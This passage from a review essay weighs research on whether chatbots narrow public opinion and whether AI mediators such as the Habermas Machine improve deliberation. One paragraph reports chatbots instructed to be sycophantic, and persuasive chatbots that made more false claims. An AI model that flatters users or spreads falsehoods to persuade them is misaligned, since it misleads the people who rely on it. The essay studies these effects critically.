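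Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that each pursue their own interest still get at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms and sources of advice there are. They call this "rather reassuring", but it still allows a loss of up to half.

The guarantee also requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Systematic bias in the advice weakens the guarantee, and enough bias removes it. People who worry about chatbots mostly worry about this kind of bias, so the theorem offers them little reassurance.

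Hiring is also an imperfect analogy for opinion, because people don't have to compete for true beliefs the way firms compete for workers. The analogy works better for choices where variety is valuable in itself, such as which lines of research to fund or which policies to try.

### The case made about language models

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) apply several of these arguments to chatbots in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that language models make people's writing, perspectives and reasoning more alike, and that this threatens groups' ability to solve problems.

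Their strongest evidence is that when models polish people's texts, it becomes harder to infer an author's politics, age or personality. They also describe experiments in which people who had help from ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas were more similar from person to person. This is the same pattern of individual gains and reduced variety across the group seen with the voters and the firms.

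The argument that similar texts lead to worse collective decisions is weaker. Most of the studies that Sourati and colleagues cite measured how alike people's output was, and few measured whether groups then made worse decisions. They also cite Hong and Page for the claim that varied groups "consistently outperform" groups of the most able people, which is a stronger claim than that work can support after Thompson's critique. They acknowledge that too much diversity makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate, and that some standardisation can help.

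If variety is valuable, developers need a way to measure it without rewarding nonsense. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) proposes judging models by how many of the valid answers to a question they make available. False claims add nothing to this measure, whereas the score in the study by Wright and colleagues counted true and false claims alike.

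In tests, current models gave only a small share of the possible valid answers. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know of at least 200 others. Asking for several answers at once or for further alternatives produced many more valid names, but the models still missed much of the list. Users who don't ask for more may therefore get a narrower account than the model could have given them.

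Kirsten and colleagues don't think models should always offer as much variety as possible, because a user often needs a short, standard answer. They are more concerned about a lack of variety when someone wants to learn or compare, or when a model gives the same few examples to a whole population.

Their proposal is harder to apply to political controversies. Anyone can check whether a proof is valid, but people who disagree about abortion also disagree about which arguments are valid. Kirsten and colleagues leave open who should decide which ones are. Whoever drew up the test's list of acceptable answers would have the influence over framing that the test was meant to reveal.

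### When it makes sense to defer to experts

The point of an inquiry is to find an answer, so agreement can be a success, although the arguments for diversity can make it sound like a failure. It would be odd to regret that people no longer disagree about whether smoking causes cancer. As Mill thought, a false belief may sharpen other people's arguments. But that benefit is small if few people bother to argue against the belief, and the belief can harm the person who holds it, for example by leading them to refuse a vaccine.

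Agreement on facts can also make the remaining disagreement more useful. In the minimum-wage example from the first section, suppose one side believes the rise will eliminate 5,000 jobs and the other believes it will eliminate none. They may spend the debate accusing each other of lying. If both accept an estimate of 500, they can argue about whether a raise for 40,000 workers is worth the loss of those jobs.

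People can also grow more alike while each becomes better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when members of a group share their sources, they differ less from one another, but each draws on a wider range of information. A chatbot would have this effect if it told five residents about one another's concerns. If it instead replaced all five concerns with a single estimate of jobs lost, the residents would become just as similar, but most of them would know less about the issue.

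For most factual questions, the best a person can do is defer to experts, because nobody has time to check the evidence on vaccines, bridge design and monetary policy. But relying on a single expert is risky. Patients who trusted Didier Raoult, an expert on infectious disease, over the rest of his field got bad advice. If eleven experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right almost 99% of the time. A chatbot that faithfully reported that majority would be the 99% source in the table, and copying its answers would do the public no harm.

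But if the eleven experts all learned the subject from the same flawed study, or all began to rely on the same chatbot, their agreement would be worth little more than one expert's opinion. Williams's hope that chatbots will pull the public towards expert opinion therefore depends on experts continuing to reach their conclusions separately. For the same reason, disagreement among researchers is more valuable than disagreement among the people who follow them, and knowledge collapse would be more dangerous among researchers than among people discussing the news.

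Experts sometimes agree and turn out to be wrong. Kitcher describes how most geologists in the 1920s and 1930s rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move, because physical calculations seemed to show that the necessary forces were impossibly large. Members of the public who deferred to them were mistaken but not foolish, since without training they had no good way of knowing better. A few geologists who could work on the theory, such as Alexander du Toit, kept it alive. Even a thousand laypeople who believed it on a hunch would have contributed very little.

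Laypeople sometimes have evidence that experts lack. A tenant knows whether her landlord has stopped doing repairs, and a restaurant owner knows whose hours he plans to cut. If they accept a chatbot's summary of the research and stop mentioning what they have seen, that evidence may never reach the experts. People can avoid this by keeping what they have observed separate from what they conclude. The tenant can accept that the economists are probably right on average and still report that her building is falling apart.

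### When no expert can settle the dispute

Condorcet's theorem applies only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that political decisions usually depend on values as well as facts, and that philosophers disagree about whether values can be correct at all. A standard that a society had already settled on would meet the theorem's requirement, even if there were no objective moral truths. But if people are still arguing over the standard, a large majority is no evidence that its answer is right.

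Expertise doesn't settle questions of value either. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but their training doesn't determine how many would be too many. Doctors can describe how a fetus develops, but they can't settle when abortion is wrong. A philosopher may be better than most people at spotting bad arguments about abortion, but philosophers who reason equally well reach opposite conclusions, so it isn't obvious which of them to defer to.

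Being right about the facts doesn't give experts the authority to decide for everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by the most competent. Estlund grants that some people may judge political questions better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so everyone else could fairly object to being ruled by them. A company that trains a popular chatbot to favour one side of a moral dispute invites a similar objection, even if its staff have thought carefully about the question.

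Chatbots often mix facts and values in the same sentence. If a chatbot writes that "most economists consider the increase too large", a reader may defer to this as a finding, although "too large" includes a judgment about how to weigh the workers who gain against those who lose their jobs. Most of the systems Timoneda tested separated facts from values roughly as they should, siding with the scientific consensus on climate change but usually declining to take a position on abortion.

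## Can chatbots improve public deliberation?

When no expert can settle a dispute, people still have to make a decision together, and they can deliberate well or badly whether or not they end up agreeing. In the minimum-wage example, the five residents would deliberate better if they knew roughly how many jobs the raise would eliminate, could explain an opponent's reasons in terms the opponent would accept, could justify their own positions, and thought opponents had a right to be heard.

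These improvements don't always occur together. For example, someone can learn a lot about wages but become ruder when discussing them. The average shift in opinion and the spread of opinion don't measure any of these improvements, so researchers have had to use other tests.

### Do people learn as much as they would from a search engine?

Whether chatbots leave people better informed depends on what they would otherwise have used. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, compared chatbots with ordinary web search. In the study, 1,147 UK residents rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using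 either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated the statements again.

After researching a topic, people believed true statements about it more and false ones less. The improvement was almost the same with chatbots as with search, but chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

The data don't quite show that the difference between chatbots and search is negligible, though the researchers treat it that way. On the scale of their statistical model, researching the issues widened the gap between people's belief in true and false statements by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to count only differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the range extends beyond that in both directions. Chatbots could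 have taught people anywhere from about a third less than search did to half more. The trial is still good evidence against the fear that people who look up politics with a chatbot come away believing more falsehoods.

In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and people learned roughly as much as they did from the ordinary version. This seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments, in which the most persuasive chatbots made more false claims. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects on different people could have cancelled out in the average.

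Researching a topic also moved people towards progressive views by about the same amount whether they used search or a chatbot. Without the search group for comparison, this shift would have looked like the effect of a slanted chatbot.

The comparison is already somewhat dated because the chatbots in the trial lacked the web access that is now common, and the search group did not have the AI summaries that search engines now show. Participants also had an assignment to complete, so the results are weaker evidence about people who ask one question in passing.

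It's also unclear how many voters do this kind of research. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. In the same survey, only 9% picked chatbots when asked which sources they had used to follow politics.

A chatbot may help more when it draws on a good source. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could use the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence. Voters who knew the least beforehand also found it easier to get information.

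### The Habermas Machine

People who disagree can learn more about an issue without learning what they have in common. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to find that common ground, called the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

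The members of a group never talk to one another. The system works like a mediator who meets each side separately:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph with their opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system uses these predictions as votes in a simulated election to choose the drafts it shows the group.
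4. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to everyone.
5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement, and the system writes new versions that take the criticisms into account.
6. The members rank the new versions and choose between the best of them and the earlier winner.

Members preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, they ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions that ignored them, so they weren't choosing a statement just because it came last.

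To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers randomly picked one member of each of 75 groups to write a competing statement, and offered that person a bonus if the group preferred it. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but no fairer and no better at including the minority's view.

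Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by the difference between the shares on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points (80 minus 20). The score rose by about 8 points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score didn't change in another 75 groups, where people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation. In an exploratory analysis, the score rose by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation mattered more than whether an AI did it.

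This differs from a fall in the spread of opinion because the score only counts how many people are on each side. It rises if one person moves from slightly against to slightly in favour, but stays the same if two strong opponents become mild ones. Also, if one group settles on yes and another on no, each group is less divided, but a country made up of such groups is not.

Tessler and colleagues had a representative sample of 200 people in the UK discuss the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, which let them check whether different groups' opinions moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison, and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Opinion on Brexit didn't change.

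A slant in the AI could produce shifts like these. The researchers argue that it didn't, because groups whose statements leaned towards a position were not significantly more likely to move towards it. But the estimated effect was in that direction (*p* = 0.15), so the AI may have had a modest influence.

### What happened to minority views

A system that seeks approval could simply please the majority. To test for this, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from against to in favour. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and the first statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms.

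People were still more likely to move towards the majority. Among discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Dissenters gained space in the text but tended to lose supporters. That may be a fair outcome for a group that has to act. But if the aim is to keep unusual views in circulation, the text is less reassuring than it looks, because some people who held those views have given them up.

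### Helping people talk to their opponents

AI can also assist people while they argue with each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 people with someone who disagreed with them for online conversations about gun regulation in the United States. In some randomly chosen pairs, GPT-3 offered one person alternative wordings before they sent a message. The suggestions restated the partner's point to show understanding, acknowledged that people may legitimately see things differently, or made the message more polite. People could edit or ignore the suggestions, but they accepted two thirds of them.

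People whose partners had this help rated the conversation more highly. Both people also became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views in public, which Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity. Their positions on guns didn't change.

This comes close to better deliberation without agreement, with two reservations. The partner felt better understood partly because of sentences GPT-3 had written, so the other person may not have understood the partner any better. The researchers confirmed that the rewritten messages covered the same topics as the originals, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that AI edits can keep a post's topic while shifting its stance.

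Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, found a similar pattern in the United States and Britain. They used a language model to write political messages that varied in how well they justified a position, in tone and in willingness to compromise. Together, these qualities made people 1.6 to 2 times as likely to write a high-quality reply and more open to other views, again without changing their attitudes.

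### Preparing people before they talk

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that people used before, not during, a group discussion. In the study, 1,173 Americans read about one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they thought, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered much the same questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy online in groups of three.

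Li and colleagues scored the discussions on an index that includes how well people justify their positions and whether they respect counterarguments and look for common ground. About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median video group. Written reflection made no detectable difference. The chatbot's benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed, where help is most needed.

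However, Google's Gemma 4 both powered the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument that the chatbot encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with a second model's and had people check 108 messages. They report that the scores were reliable, which reduces this worry.

Before the discussion, chatbot users reported more empathy for opponents and a better understanding of their reasons than people who had reflected in writing. Most differences between the three conditions had faded by the end. Talking to real opponents seems to have given everyone much of the empathy and understanding that some had already gained from the chatbot.

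Opinions within groups grew closer in all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two group members who disagreed most shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after the video. Judging by the reported *p*-values, chance could easily explain the differences between the three conditions. Li and colleagues caution that they built this chatbot to ask questions, whereas commercial chatbots mostly answer them.

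A chatbot that challenges people may be useful but unpopular. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people use a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. The chatbot opposed their views, reinforced them or covered both sides. People who used the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more but trusted it less. Those who used the reinforcing one spoke more agreeably to the next person they met.

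In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, participants talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had picked. The researchers measured how much more warmly participants felt towards their own party than towards the other one. Compared with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, one from the other party that agreed reduced this gap by 5.3 points, or 11% of its original size, and one from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points. Participants' own positions didn't change, and they found these conversations less satisfying.

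The version with an agreeing opponent mainly made people warmer towards the other party, while the version with a dissenting ally mainly made them cooler towards their own. Both changes count as less polarization on this measure, but only the first is clearly an improvement. The effect on warmth was short-lived, and the researchers regard the chatbot as a way to study political conversation, not as a treatment for wide use.

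### How much does discussion among people change the spread?

Expecting chatbots to bring opinions together would be unfair if people who deliberate without them don't converge either. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two large online deliberative polls run with Meta, one in 2022 on the metaverse (a virtual world Meta was developing) and one in 2023 on generative AI. Unlike many such events, both had a control group that answered the two surveys without deliberating.

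The researchers measured spread by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. They also measured how much people changed places, using Kendall's τ (the Greek letter tau):

τ = (pairs of people in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs.

If everyone stays in the same order, τ is 1, even if the whole group moves or spreads out. When the people at 30 and 70 trade opinions in the first section's table, seven of the ten pairs keep their order and three reverse, so τ is 0.4.

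| Event and group | Median change in variance | Questions on which variance rose | Median τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, deliberated | −4.0% | 28 of 71 | 0.25 |
| 2022, surveyed only | −6.8% | 2 of 71 | 0.30 |
| 2023, deliberated | −9.3% | 4 of 44 | 0.33 |
| 2023, surveyed only | −5.8% | 1 of 44 | 0.39 |

Opinions grew slightly closer even in the control groups, who only answered the same questions twice. Repeating the survey can therefore partly explain a fall in spread after a deliberative poll, such as the one DeliberationBench used as a standard for chatbots. Compared with the control groups, deliberation raised the standard deviation of answers to a typical question by about 2% in 2022 and lowered it by about 1% in 2023. A chatbot that leaves the spread roughly unchanged does no worse than deliberation.

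Deliberation had a more consistent effect on who agreed with whom. τ was lower among those who deliberated on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting together. But the effect was small. In 2022, about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% in the control group. Most of the reordering happened without discussion, probably because people answered inconsistently or reconsidered on their own.

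In a third event, at 38 American colleges and universities, groups moved further towards a proposal when speakers expressed more support for it. The link was stronger when speakers gave more examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced more new ideas. Nobody varied the speeches experimentally, so the briefing materials may have already changed speakers' minds before they spoke.

### Is computed consensus real?

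The strongest critics of these tools doubt that agreement found by a computer is real agreement. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, makes this case mainly against Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's government has often used. People submit short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply. Polis groups people by how they voted and identifies as consensus the statements that won the most support in every group.

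A Dutch civic association tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told Connor that there were "no substantive connections" between the statements Polis had identified. The software analyses how people vote on statements without analysing what the statements mean. Polis's developers have experimented with language models, but Connor fears that adding them will produce "illusions of consensus", generic statements that many people can accept because they leave out the real conflict.

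For example, all five residents might endorse a statement that wages should be fair to workers and affordable for small businesses, and then vote as they would have anyway.

This criticism applies less to the Habermas Machine than to Polis. Its users write out their reasons, criticise the draft and then judge the result, and many also changed their position on the specific question. Tessler and colleagues add that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a continuing disagreement. This is a good reply, but it means we can't tell from a high approval rating whether a group has settled its dispute or only agrees on how to describe it. To find out, someone would have to ask the group to make a decision that requires some members to give something up.

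Another objection is that deliberation doesn't hold a democracy together. Connor draws on political scientists who think AI engineers have misunderstood how democratic publics work and have tried to remove conflict and power from politics. On this view, people form their political opinions largely as members of parties, unions, churches and movements. They accept compromises, and even defeats, because they expect to bargain with the same opponents again. People who meet for an hour to approve a paragraph don't expect to bargain with each other again, and nobody is committed to carrying out their decision.

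Doctors, patients and donor families in the United States took about a decade to settle on an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, and not everyone was happy with it. A language model could perhaps have drafted the same compromise in seconds. But the people affected would not have bargained over it, and they might have had less reason to accept it when it went against them.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly accepts the Habermas Machine's results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who deal only with a mediator lose the chance to build relationships with one another. One argument for the machine is that citizens' assemblies are expensive and small, and most people will never sit in one. A union or a party could also use it to find out what its own members think.

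Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that when power is unequal and moral disagreement is deep, people need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests, and that some aspects of democratic participation are valuable in themselves. But they think the models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. By this standard, using a chatbot to prepare for a town meeting is welcome, but using one to write the meeting's resolution needs much more justification.

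### Designs that keep disagreement visible

Most of the tools above were designed to help people who already know they disagree, but an ordinary chatbot user may never find out that a disagreement exists. Several proposals would instead change the chatbot's answers.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots show several characters at once, each with its own perspective, so that users have to compare them instead of accepting one finished answer. The paper reviews earlier research and doesn't test the idea on people. It also points out that most work on making AI more pluralistic relies on automated scores or expert ratings, not on ordinary users.

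The voices would usually come from the same model, so they could all omit the same argument. They might also make a shared mistake more convincing. Song and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people tended to conform when several chatbots presented similar arguments.

A chatbot could also show competing framings, like the two accounts of the minimum-wage vote in the first section. Researchers have tested simpler forms of balance on people. Epstein and colleagues used alternating search results, and Song's study used a chatbot that covered both sides. But these tests balanced arguments for and against a position the researchers had already defined, so they don't show how people respond to two accounts that disagree about what the dispute is.

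A model can write several statements that together represent the different camps, instead of drafting one for everyone. Lazar and Manuali describe a project, Generative Social Choice, that aims to give every sufficiently large group with similar views its own statement. In a trial of this design on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. This shows that a model can describe a divided public in terms its members recognise, but not that reading the other camps' statements helps people understand those camps.

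Finally, a chatbot can retrieve information from a wider range of sources. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval made models' claims more diverse, but they didn't examine the effect on readers. BallotBot was tested on voters, but it relied on a single official guide. Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing this approach on people, using a chatbot that drew on balanced documents. Its users still tended to ask one-sided questions, so varied sources may have little effect unless the chatbot also raises arguments that the user didn't ask for.
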